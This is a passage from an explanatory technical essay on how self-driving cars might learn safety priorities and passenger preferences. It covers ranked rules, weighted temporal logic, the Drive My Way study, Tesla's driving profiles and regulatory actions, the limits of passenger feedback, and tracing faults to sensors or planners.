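Predicting new choices was a better test. The weighted sum did better at junctions and roundabouts, and the threshold did better at crosswalks. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to drivers being more cautious around pedestrians. That would fit a hierarchy that applies strictly when someone unprotected is at risk and allows trade-offs elsewhere.

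However, their threshold model isn't quite a strict order. It scores an action by its safety if that is below the threshold and by its progress if safety is above it, then compares the two actions' scores. With a threshold of 0.5, an action with a safety score of 0.4 would beat one with a safety score of 0.6 and a progress score of 0.1, although only the second is safe enough. A model that ruled out unsafe actions first might give different results.

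The drivers may also have driven in ways they would not defend. In the analysis, faster drivers tended to have lower safety weights, and few people would want a self-driving car to copy that.

### Answers richer than A or B

Newer work tries to collect more than forced choices from people. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that someone who must choose between two options can't express indifference or an unresolved conflict. A rulebook can represent both, so a program could learn to tell them apart if people could report which one applied.

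*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that ordinary comparisons can reveal how good each trajectory is overall, but not the separate goals behind that judgement. In the cyclist example, we might learn that someone prefers A without learning whether the reason was the cyclist's safety or a smoother ride. The paper's method asks people to give each pair of trajectories one of four labels, which is still less work than stating numerical weights.

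*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which no single reward can represent a set of preferences, so at least two ranked rewards are needed. It extends a version of utility theory that drops the continuity assumption. Suppose someone prefers a fast trip to a slow one, and a slow trip to a crash. Continuity requires that they accept some small enough chance of a crash to get the fast trip. Someone who ranks avoiding crashes strictly above speed would refuse any such chance, however small.

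Questions about risk are therefore a natural way to look for a strict order, but they have the same limit as the comparisons above. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million chance might accept one in a billion. People are also bad at judging such small probabilities, so their answers might depend more on the wording of the question than on their priorities.

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a method for learning an order that can leave some outcomes unranked relative to each other. The method covers goals that unfold over time, such as stopping before a crosswalk and moving on once it is clear. The paper shows that the learning problem is computationally hard, so its algorithm first builds a partial order from the examples and then simplifies it by merging similar cases. Most methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that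 a single reward function ranks every outcome.

Some driving research focuses on learning conditions instead of ranks. *DRIVE* (2025) argues that a single reward poorly represents things like comfort margins and hesitation that depends on the situation, and calls for learning rules that allow exceptions with some probability. In *FLoRA*, Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) learned logical rules from recordings of human driving in four cities. They supplied 83 building blocks, such as "the plan is comfortable" and "the car is overtaking", and a program learned how to combine them.

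One learned rule requires a comfortable plan if the car has a safe margin before any collision. This works much like a priority, because the rule no longer requires comfort when safety is at stake. Another rule allows the car to exceed the speed limit only when overtaking. Many traffic laws forbid speeding even then, so the program learned behaviour that legislators might not want to endorse.

In simulations where other vehicles followed their recorded paths, the learned rules scored 0.92 out of 1 for choosing among proposed trajectories, compared with 0.90 for rules written by experts. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, the scores were 0.93 and 0.91. The gains are modest, but the learned rules did not require careful tuning by experts.

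Xiong and colleagues trained their program only on good driving, which a rule that accepts everything would fit perfectly. Without a correction, the program learned such useless rules, so the researchers gradually tightened thresholds and favoured "and" over "or". Good driving also contains few cases in which a driver must choose between two serious violations, which is when a priority hierarchy matters most. Pairwise comparisons can supply such cases because researchers can simulate bad choices that nobody should make on a real road.

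In this literature, researchers still assume the order more often than they learn it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a separate paper that shares its main title with the work on continuity, trains a driving program with ranked rewards. The designers appear to have supplied the ranking. Combining such a planner with a learned order would be straightforward in principle if the order were reliable.

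### What averaging hides

All of these methods need to handle disagreement. In the crowd's data, the vote was near-unanimous for only 45% of pairs, and for 11% the winner got at most 60% of the votes. Helou and colleagues reduced each pair's votes to a single winner for training, so a 13-to-11 vote counted the same as a 24-to-0 vote.

The models recovered some of the lost information. Their predictions tended to be more confident on pairs where people had agreed, with a correlation of 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. But confidence doesn't show why people disagreed. Everyone might have found the choice difficult, or two groups might each have been quite certain of opposite answers.

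Suppose 60% of people always put clearance above staying in the lane, and 40% always do the reverse. Labelling each comparison of the two by majority vote would put clearance first every time. A program that learned this order could score 100% on those labels without representing the view that 40% of people consistently hold.

The majority may not even have an order. Suppose three equally large groups rank three trajectories as follows:

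- The first group prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The second prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The third prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Two-thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Each person is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, so no strict order of trajectories or single score can match all three votes.

The Bradley–Terry model would hide these circular votes by giving all three trajectories the same score. If the groups were unequal in size, the scores would differ, and the labels would form a ranking that contradicted at least one majority vote. *ScenicRules* uses the same procedure to produce its labels. Circular choices by one person would also be useful evidence, because that person might be ignoring small differences on a higher goal, as in Wongpiromsarn's example. Giving each trajectory a single score removes that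 evidence.

A better approach is to keep the individual votes and test whether the annotators form groups. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* describes earlier work that treats each group's preferences as a separate objective. This produces a set of driving policies in which no group can do better without another doing worse. Someone must still choose one policy, but they can see which groups would be worse off under it.

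The choice of annotators also matters. Everyone in the crowd had extensive driving experience, so the data contain no judgements from people who have never driven, including children and many people who depend on walking. Mayer and colleagues found that people who imagined being pedestrians were more willing to sacrifice a passenger than people who imagined being in the car. An order learned from drivers could therefore be unfair to pedestrians even if it summarised the drivers' views accurately.

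Disagreement is less of a problem when the choice affects nobody outside the car. If some people prefer gentle braking and others prefer a quicker trip, and both are equally safe, a car doesn't need one answer for everyone.

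## Can a car learn a passenger's preferences without becoming less safe?

Most of what a passenger might want to adjust, such as speed, following distance or how late the car brakes, also changes the chance of a crash. The car therefore needs a way to learn the passenger's preferences without also learning to drive less safely.

### Fixed rules, with learning below them

Censi and colleagues suggest fixing the safety rules at the top of a rulebook and learning only what lies below them. One of their examples is the minimum clearance from an obstacle, which a car could learn from data on how people drive locally. They argue that adapting the car this way cannot compromise safety, "not even with adversarial data", because no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one.

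Suppose someone gives the car thousands of fake recordings in which drivers pass parked vehicles with five centimetres to spare. The car might learn that five centimetres is enough. It still wouldn't choose a trajectory that hits a parked vehicle if another trajectory avoids it, because the rule against collisions ranks higher and the fake data can't change it.

However, passing at five centimetres is dangerous even if nothing goes wrong that time, since a door might open. If the only fixed rule is to avoid collisions, the hostile data has made the car less safe. The clearance rule therefore needs a fixed part of its own:

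$$C = \max(C_{\min}, C_{\text{learned}})$$

With a fixed minimum $C_{\min}$ of one metre, people could teach the car to leave 1.5 metres but not 0.5. The guarantee about adversarial data covers only the things that engineers have fixed so that learning cannot change them.

### A score whose sign can't change

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues turned this idea into a working method. They wrote traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the speed is always below 30 mph" or "the car eventually stops".

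Each rule gives a trajectory a score called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. Under a 30 mph limit, a car that reaches 27 mph scores 3, and one that reaches 34 mph scores −4. A rule that must "always" hold takes the lowest score over time, and one that must "eventually" hold takes the highest. Joining two rules with "and" takes the lower of their scores, and joining them with "or" takes the higher. Robustness also distinguishes between trajectories that keep the rule, which would all get a violation score of zero, so a program can use it to represent a passenger's preferences.

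To personalise the score, the program multiplies its parts by weights. If a trajectory scores $r_1$ on one rule and $r_2$ on another, the weighted score for keeping both is:

$$\min(w_1r_1, w_2r_2)$$

The program searches for positive weights that give the preferred trajectory the higher score in as many of a person's comparisons as possible. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and neither does taking the lowest or highest of several numbers with the same sign. So whatever weights the program learns, a trajectory scores above zero if it keeps the rules and below zero if it breaks them.

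For example, suppose a car at a stop sign must stand still at some moment before it crosses the line. Karagulle and colleagues represent standing still with a signal $b$ that is $+\infty$ when the car is standing still and $-\infty$ when it isn't. The more obvious condition, that the speed $v$ is at least zero and at most zero, would be scored as the lower of $v$ and $-v$. That score is never above zero, so every full stop would tie at zero and the program could learn nothing from comparing them.

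To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the program checks the car only at three and four seconds into its approach. If $d$ is the distance left to the line in metres, the score is:

$$\max\big(w_3\min(d_3,b_3),\; w_4\min(d_4,b_4)\big)$$

| Approach | When and where it stands still | Score with $w_3=1$, $w_4=1$ | Score with $w_3=1$, $w_4=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stop | At 4 s, 2 m before the line | 2 | 0.4 |
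| Early stop | At 3 s, 0.5 m before the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rolling stop | Never | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |

With equal weights, the late stop ranks first. If a passenger prefers the early stop, the program can learn a lower weight for the fourth second, which ranks the early stop first. But no positive weights rank the rolling stop above either of them. If a passenger says they prefer the rolling stop, the program can't fit that answer, so it fits as many of the other answers as it can.

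The guarantee doesn't depend on the infinities. If the rule counted any speed up to 0.1 metres per second as standing still, a car whose lowest speed was 2.1 metres per second would score −2. A weight of 0.01 would raise that to −0.02, which is still below the score of any car that came to a full stop.

The rule in the study also requires that the car's speed never drop below zero, so the car can't roll backwards. A stopped car scores exactly zero on this part too, so the score needs a similar correction before the program can rank one full stop above another.

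The method strictly separates trajectories that keep all the rules from those that break any, but it doesn't rank the rules, which matters when every available trajectory breaks at least one. Suppose one trajectory scores −2 for passing too close to a pedestrian, another scores −1 for crossing a lane line, and each keeps the other rule. With equal weights, crossing the line scores better. But if the passenger's comparisons gave the pedestrian rule a weight of 0.3 and the lane rule a weight of 1, the close pass would score −0.6 and win, even though nobody had asked the passenger about that choice. A safer design would use the learned weights only while some trajectory keeps every rule, and switch to a fixed rulebook when none does.

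### Fifty comparisons each

Karagulle and colleagues tried the method with eight people aged 25 to 35, six of them men. The simulated car approached a stop sign in one scenario and a crosswalk with a pedestrian crossing in the other. For each scenario, the researchers generated 100 rule-following trajectories and made 50 pairs, each with two trajectories different enough for people to tell apart. The program learned from 35 of a person's answers and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits of the answers.

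They compared the method with two standard ones, a Bradley–Terry model like the one behind the crowd-learned orders and a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, here "prefers the first" and "prefers the second". For the stop sign, they also used one participant's answers to test whether each method would choose a trajectory that followed the rule over one that broke it.

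| Method | Predicts choices, stop sign | Predicts choices, crosswalk | Chooses the full stop | Same, after training on violations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The methods predicted people's preferences about equally well. Each split had 15 test answers, so a single answer changes the accuracy by almost seven percentage points, and the small differences in the first two columns mean little. The results do suggest that fixing the rules didn't reduce accuracy.

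The 100% for weighted logic follows from the mathematics, so the other two figures are more informative. Both standard methods learned only from lawful driving, and both scored below the 50% expected from choosing at random. A program that has learned that someone likes a smooth, quick approach can keep favoring that approach even when it becomes illegal.

Adding 50 pairs with a violation raised the support vector machine's score to 100%, so ordinary learning can pick up a rule from examples. But the test had only 50 pairs, so the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. Engineers would also have to think of the violations in advance and simulate them realistically.

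The weights came from trying 1,000 random settings and keeping the best, because the alternative, gradual improvement from a starting point, was slow and never finished for the crosswalk. In Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, an exact method replaces the random search. It first removes the parts of a formula that can't affect the result, which leaves only scores of the same sign. It then takes logarithms, which turn each product of a weight and a score into a sum:

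$$\log(wr) = \log w + \log r$$

Standard software can then find the best weights, given enough time. The new version also accepts rankings and demonstrations as well as comparisons.

Its tests did not involve passengers. In one, a simulated robot crossed a room with an obstacle, and reversing one of five answers changed its path. The method therefore responds to small differences in taste, but one careless answer could also change how a car drives. In the other test, the program learned from three past Formula 1 races at Monza to predict the finishing order in 2025. Among cars that finished, it ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly in the past races, compared with 86.7% for random search, but it did no better on the 2025 race, at 81.7% compared with 82.5%.

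Karagulle and colleagues found that fifty comparisons could be overwhelming, and they plan to have the program pick the most informative questions. When they asked the stop-sign questions twice, all the methods made worse predictions for people whose answers had changed.

### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Copying how the passenger drives would be easier than asking questions. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people would like a car that drove as they do. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as passengers while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving.

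On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of four tasks. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One participant, responding to a recording of their own driving, complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

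The preference for caution varied by task. Basu and colleagues found a clear difference on only two of the four tasks, and on one task people on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. The sample was also small, and the main statistical test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

Newer research is fairly consistent with this. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites earlier studies in which drivers tended to prefer a style like their own, but adds that most drivers don't know which settings they prefer. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of where the car positions itself in its lane, only some people preferred their own style. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to other traffic. These findings are compatible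 if people want a car that drives the way they believe they drive.

This makes demonstrations a poor way to learn what passengers want, because people can show a car how they drive but not how they want to be driven. Asking them to compare rides avoids that problem. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, a dissertation that followed the simulator study, Basu also asked people why they preferred one ride to another. With their answers, the program learned their preferences more accurately than it did from comparisons alone.

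It also suggests that safety and personal taste conflict less often than one might fear, since many passengers want the car to drive more cautiously than they would. But *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context* raises the possibility that people will become comfortable with more aggressive driving as they grow to trust the technology.

### Asking the car to hurry

Newer driving models can respond to ordinary language. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with a model that turns camera images and text into steering and speed. They recorded 30 people driving 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, trained the model to reproduce each person's habits, and then trained it to respond to requests such as "I'm late for work".

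During that training, the model received a reward for each action:

$$R = w_sR_{\text{safety}} + w_eR_{\text{efficiency}} + w_cR_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety part is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed speed. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. A language model chose the weights and the threshold for each request, within limits set for each style, and experts reviewed them.

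The request can therefore change how much safety counts. Suppose a slow manoeuvre scores 1 for safety, 0.4 for efficiency and 1 for comfort, and a fast one scores 0, 1 and 1. With the weights the researchers used for comparison (0.35, 0.35 and 0.30), the slow manoeuvre wins by 0.79 to 0.65. If a request to hurry changed the weights to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the fast one would win by 0.8 to 0.7. The request can also change what counts as safe. If it lowered the threshold from five seconds to three, the car with four seconds to spare would pass the safety test instead of failing it.

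The table gives results from a standard set of simulated routes, where a crash ended the attempt. In the "Fixed weights" version, requests changed only the thresholds for safety and comfort.

| Version and request | Routes completed successfully | Average speed (m/s) | Distance to car ahead (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, aggressive | 65.8% | 7.66 | 26.0 |
| Original model, conservative | 65.6% | 7.21 | 29.1 |
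| Fixed weights, aggressive | 71.0% | 7.86 | 26.5 |
| Fixed weights, conservative | 71.1% | 7.75 | 26.9 |
| Full version, aggressive | 67.4% | 7.72 | 26.4 |
| Full version, conservative | 71.6% | 6.18 | 30.1 |

The full version did slightly better than the original model even when asked to drive aggressively. Wang and colleagues think this is because the original had no explicit reward for safety. But asking the full version to drive aggressively rather than conservatively lowered its success rate by four percentage points. With fixed weights, that drop disappeared, and so did most of the difference in driving style. The results don't separate crashes from other failures, so the loss of safety could be larger or smaller than the four-point drop suggests.

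In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive request lowered the overall driving score for one driver's profile from 95 to 84, while three other profiles lost two points or less. Each figure comes from only three routes, but a small average loss can hide a large one in the situations that matter most.

The personal profiles worked well by the researchers' own measure. Ten evaluators compared the model's driving with recordings of four real drivers and gave average similarity ratings of about 8 out of 10. But similarity may be the wrong target if passengers want a car that drives more cautiously than they do.

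*Drive My Way* has no hard safety limit, since safety is one term in a weighted sum. The researchers compared it with an older method that lets each person set only the balance of speed and comfort, so passengers can't change the weight on safety. *StyleDrive* (2025) provides real driving data labelled by style, and found that models given a style preference drove more like people. This doesn't show that the models drove safely, because the people they resemble may drive aggressively. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a later benchmark, concludes that the field still lacks a general method for safe and efficient personalisation.

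Of these methods, only weighted temporal logic guarantees that a learned preference can't outrank a safety rule, and the evidence for it so far comes from a few simple scenarios. A language model could interpret "I'm late" and adjust the weights for efficiency and comfort, while a fixed minimum time to collision rules out the riskiest trajectories before the weights are applied.

### Driving modes on sale

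Tesla has already offered a setting that allowed the rolling stop in the example above. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, had an "Assertive" profile in which the car "may perform rolling stops", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs*. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022). The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, it had a clear enough view, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

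Tesla had thus ranked some safety conditions above the driver's preference, but ranked the legal duty to stop below it. After two meetings with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes caused by the function. The case for the recall doesn't depend on a crash, because all the conditions relied on what the car had detected. A full stop gives the car and everyone else another second or two to notice a cyclist it has missed.

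Tesla's current software has five speed profiles. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, describes them as follows:

- **Sloth**, the default, drives under the speed limit.
- **Chill** keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane.
- **Standard** drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic.
- **Hurry** drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- **Mad Max** is faster still, with even more lane changes.

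Only the description of the Sloth profile mentions staying under the speed limit. According to the release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed, and the control that used to set an exact maximum speed now switches between profiles.

In October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that Mad Max could exceed speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the person at the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes, according to Carrier Management (2025).

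The Swedish Transport Administration went further in June 2026, urging the European Union not to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving software until Tesla removed its ability to speed (Teslarati, *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'*). Belgium was among the countries that had already approved it. In tests around Brussels, a Belgian road-safety group found that the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it entered and tried to pass cyclists where this was prohibited (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

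A defender of the profiles could reply that human drivers speed every day, and that driving much slower than the surrounding traffic creates dangers too. That might justify some flexibility on a fast motorway, but it is a weak argument in a 30 km/h zone, where the limit mainly protects pedestrians and cyclists, who haven't agreed to the driver's choice of profile.

Holding the driver responsible can work while someone is supervising the car. In a car without a driver, nobody would be there to overrule a profile that made the car go too fast, so the software would have to limit the speed.

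Many owners also want a profile to control only driving style and leave the top speed to them, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, an August 2026 article on a Chinese technology site. Some complained that Standard was too fast, and others that Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, nevertheless confirmed that the company had no plans to restore the old maximum-speed setting and was working to fit the software to drivers' preferences.

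If Tesla learns those preferences from the moments when drivers take over, it will need to know why they did. An earlier version of the software asked them to choose between "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other", and the menu stayed on the screen until they answered. Many owners were so annoyed by this that they always pressed "Critical", according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). A program that accepted those answers as accurate would have treated a missed turning as a near-crash. Tesla dropped the menu in November 2026.

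### Passengers don't feel the crash that didn't happen

Passengers feel a harsh stop and notice a delay, but even careful, honest ones usually can't tell that a manoeuvre has lowered the chance of a crash from one in a million to one in ten million. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay warn that learning methods generally assume people prefer safe options, an assumption that could be fatal where users can't reliably judge safety. Passenger feedback measures perceived safety and comfort, the second and third goals in Gilpin's hierarchy, much better than the first, actual safety.

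A good example is ignoring low-confidence detections to give a smoother ride. Suppose a car makes an uncertain detection on one trip in 1,000, and one in 100 of these detections is a real person in its path. As before, a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Passengers rate each trip out of five stars. A needless stop lowers the rating by two stars, and a collision lowers it by four, the most the scale allows.

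| Per million trips | Car brakes for uncertain detections | Car ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | 990 | 0 |
| Collisions | 0 | 10 |
| Total harm, in needless stops | 990 | 10,000 |
| Stars lost | 1,980 | 40 |

Ignoring the detections does ten times as much harm as braking for them but loses about a fiftieth as many stars. The ratings would favour braking only if a collision lost the car more than 198 stars. Comparing rides has the same problem. In 10,000 trips with each version, the braking car would make about ten needless stops, while the car that ignores detections would have a 90% chance of hitting nobody. A program that learned from those trips would usually find about ten complaints against the safer car and none against the more dangerous one.

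Fixed safety rules don't automatically prevent this. Suppose a car has a rule to stay at least two metres from every person it has detected. If $d_i$ is the distance to person $i$, its robustness is:

$$r = \min_i(d_i - 2)$$

Now suppose the car is about to pass one metre from someone it has detected with 40% confidence, and the next nearest person is six metres away. The rule gives a score of −1, so the car should choose another trajectory. But if feedback has taught the car to ignore detections below 50% confidence, it leaves out the first person and the score rises to 4. The score is a minimum over the people the car counts, so ignoring more detections can never make the car look less safe by its own rule. The guarantee about the score's sign still holds, but it covers only the people the car counts, and feedback has changed who they are.

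### What to do about it

The most direct safeguard is to prevent passengers' feedback from changing what the car detects or how much risk it accepts. Engineers would set the confidence threshold for braking using crash records, simulations and near misses. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they reveal problems sooner. The car would then use feedback only to choose among trajectories that met the fixed limits. On the figures above, it would still make the 990 needless stops per million trips that passengers dislike.

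Passengers' complaints would still be useful because they reveal a problem, even if passengers can't know how to fix it. With better sensing, the car could distinguish more of the false alarms from real people. It could also slow gently at first, as with the lorry in the fog. If a gentle slowdown lowered the rating by a quarter of a star instead of two, the total loss would fall from 1,980 stars to about 250. This works only when the car detects the object early enough to wait for more evidence and still have room to stop.

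Another option is to let preferences move the safety margins in one direction only. A nervous passenger could ask for a longer following distance, but nobody could ask for one below the fixed minimum. Basu and colleagues found a preference for defensive driving, which suggests that many passengers would hardly notice the restriction. But their simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. Real passengers might find a defensive car less appealing after feeling it brake hard a few times. More cautious driving isn't always safer either, since a car that brakes too often is more likely to be hit from behind.

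Before asking for a rating, a car could also tell passengers what it was responding to. Someone who sees a replay of a child stepping out from behind a van may forgive the harsh stop. Asking for reasons, as Basu did, would help separate "you braked too hard" from "you shouldn't have braked". But an explanation can change how safe people feel without changing how safe they are. In a study by the University of Michigan School of Information, riders who thought an automated car had a trait such as agreeableness or conscientiousness rated their safety 8.9% to 13.8% higher than those who didn't. A company that optimised for such ratings might work on making the car seem agreeable before improving its braking.

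Perceived safety still matters. Frightened passengers may grab the wheel at the wrong moment or go back to driving themselves, which could be more dangerous. Jerky braking can also injure people, so a complaint about it is sometimes about a real risk. These are reasons for the car to learn from passengers' feelings within the fixed limits.

The ratings also leave out the people most at risk in the example. The ten collisions are with people on the road, who don't rate the trip, and the passenger who rates it may be unhurt. A company could ask cyclists and pedestrians to report close passes, which they feel much more strongly than the passenger does.

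## Can a car learn from people which subsystem to trust?

With enough complaints about hard stops, a car could learn to brake more gently. Learning which subsystem to trust is harder, because passengers feel the braking but never see the lidar's distances or the camera system's labels. To improve its ranking of subsystems, a program would have to trace a complaint back to the subsystem that caused the hard stop.

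### One complaint, three causes

Suppose a car doing 30 mph on a city street brakes at about 6 metres per second squared, stops within 15 metres, and gets a complaint from its passenger. Any of these histories would feel the same from the back seat:

| Cause | What happened | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| False lidar alarm | Steam from a manhole reflected the laser pulses, and nothing solid was there | Less trust in lidar near steam |
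| Vision miss | Lidar detected a pedestrian at 40 metres, but the camera system didn't until 15, and the car waited for both to agree | More trust in lidar |
| Poor planner | Both detected the pedestrian at 40 metres, but the planner put off braking until 15 | The planner |

If the car had started braking for the pedestrian at 40 metres, about 2.2 metres per second squared would have been enough.

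Trusting lidar less in response to the complaint would correct the false alarm. After the vision miss, it would be the opposite of what was needed, and the car might brake even later next time. If the planner was at fault, it would leave the fault in place and make the car rely less on a sensor that had worked.

Collecting more complaints doesn't solve this. By Bayes' rule, a complaint changes the odds between two causes only if one of them produces more complaints than the other:

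$$\frac{P(\text{lidar}\mid\text{complaint})}{P(\text{vision}\mid\text{complaint})} = \frac{P(\text{lidar})}{P(\text{vision})} \times \frac{P(\text{complaint}\mid\text{lidar})}{P(\text{complaint}\mid\text{vision})}$$

If passengers complain equally often after both, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Passengers who saw the pedestrian would probably complain less, so complaints might help distinguish needless stops from necessary ones. But passengers would see the same pedestrian whether the camera system or the planner was late, so their complaints can't be used to tell which one was.

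Engineers have the same difficulty with crashes. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that fails to stop and hits another. The perception module may have missed the other car, or the control module may not have sent the signal to brake.

One way to find the cause is to rerun the event with one subsystem's output corrected. In the example, correcting the lidar would prevent the stop only if the alarm was false, and correcting the camera system would make the stop gentle only if the camera system had been late. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for simulated collisions in which a single module had made an error in the last half second. Correcting that module's output prevented 89% of the collisions attributed to perception and 89% of those attributed to prediction.

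For planning and control, the "correct" output was immediate braking, which prevented every collision. This is weak evidence about blame, because immediate braking can prevent a collision that another module caused. Using immediate braking as the correct output also wouldn't help with a complaint about hard braking.

Often no single module causes a collision. Wang and colleagues ran two existing programs that search for dangerous scenarios. They couldn't attribute the collision to one module in 47 of 98 cases from one program and 190 of 265 from the other. Usually several modules had made errors before the impact.

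Most errors also have no visible effect. When the researchers altered the boxes around detected objects by up to 10%, only about 3% of previously safe runs failed, and alterations of up to 50% made 19% fail. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that a perception error can leave a car's behaviour unchanged. Passengers' feedback therefore misses many of a sensor's mistakes, including some that would be dangerous in other situations.

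Full recordings make it much easier to trace a failure to a module. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which language models propose which module failed and check each proposal against the car's logs. In one real bug, a car failed to overtake because its prediction module predicted that the vehicle ahead would get in the way, although the recording showed that vehicle barely moving.

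The tool identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs, but for only three without its reconstruction of the traffic scene. All the bugs were in prediction, planning or control, so the test doesn't show whether the tool could distinguish a lidar error from a camera error. With a tool like this, engineers would use a passenger's complaint mainly to find which recording to examine.

### Learning from a robot car's explanations

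Gilpin tried learning from the car's own explanations instead of passengers' complaints. The experiment produced new rules for a reasonableness monitor but did not rank the subsystems by how much to trust them. A new rule can still change which subsystem ADE trusts, because ADE discounts reports that a monitor flags as unreasonable.

In a laboratory basement, a small robot car with a stereo camera and a lidar drove around red, yellow and green cones that stood for traffic lights. Gilpin ran 15 colour sequences three times each, for 45 runs. Five sequences were normal, five contained an error that the program should treat as an exception, and five repeated an unusual pattern that it should learn as a new rule.

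After a run, the program processed the log as follows:

1. It looked for an error message that occurred more than once.
2. It scored the sentiment of the message from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and kept the message if the score was neutral or positive.
3. It looked for a linking word such as "before", "after" or "because", and turned the words on either side into a rule.

In the published example, the log twice records the error "red appeared after green", because the car had met no yellow cone in between. The program wrote a rule that accepts red after green. Gilpin's text describes the lesson as green after yellow, but the log and the rule both show red after green. Gilpin reports that the program added rules only for the repeated patterns, as intended.

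The experiment shows that a program can turn a log into a working rule. But it used no human feedback, and repetition is a poor test of whether a sensor is right, because a faulty sensor often repeats the same mistake. A program that accepts whatever recurs would reject a single glitch but accept a permanent fault. Uber's software changed its label for Herzberg many times, so a monitor trained this way might have learned that changing labels are normal.

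The sentiment score was supposed to keep out dangerous lessons, but it is based on individual words, not their combined meaning. "I saw a car run a red light" scored 0, which the program treats as acceptable. A sentence saying that "nothing bad happened" after a yellow light scored −3, and replacing "bad" with "good" changed the score to 3.

Gilpin warns of a similar mistake, in which a car repeatedly sees emergency vehicles pass red lights and concludes that it may pass them too. The program didn't use that kind of context, so Gilpin thinks a person would have to verify what it learns before anyone used it on real roads. The program also couldn't form a rule from an explanation that contained none of the linking words, and it worked on logs after the drive instead of during it.

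### Once in 200 years

Suppose a dangerous conflict between subsystems, such as the radar's report of a lorry in fog, arises once in 100,000 rides. A passenger who takes 500 rides a year will meet one every 200 years on average. The chance of meeting none in 50 years, or 25,000 rides, is:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{25{,}000} \approx 0.78$$

A car therefore can't learn how to settle such conflicts from its own passenger, however patient the passenger is.

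A company can pool data from its whole fleet. Tesla had nearly half a million subscribers to its driving software in spring 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. If a fleet of that size carried several types of sensor and each car made 500 trips a year, it would encounter about 2,500 of these conflicts annually. If those were spread evenly over 50 combinations of sensors, weather and objects, the company would have 50 cases of each. Fifty cases could show that a sensor is right about 80% of the time, give or take 11 percentage points, but they would be too few to establish an error rate of one in 1,000.

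Pooling also can't add information that drivers never had. None of the options in Tesla's takeover menu, as Electrek lists them, named a subsystem.

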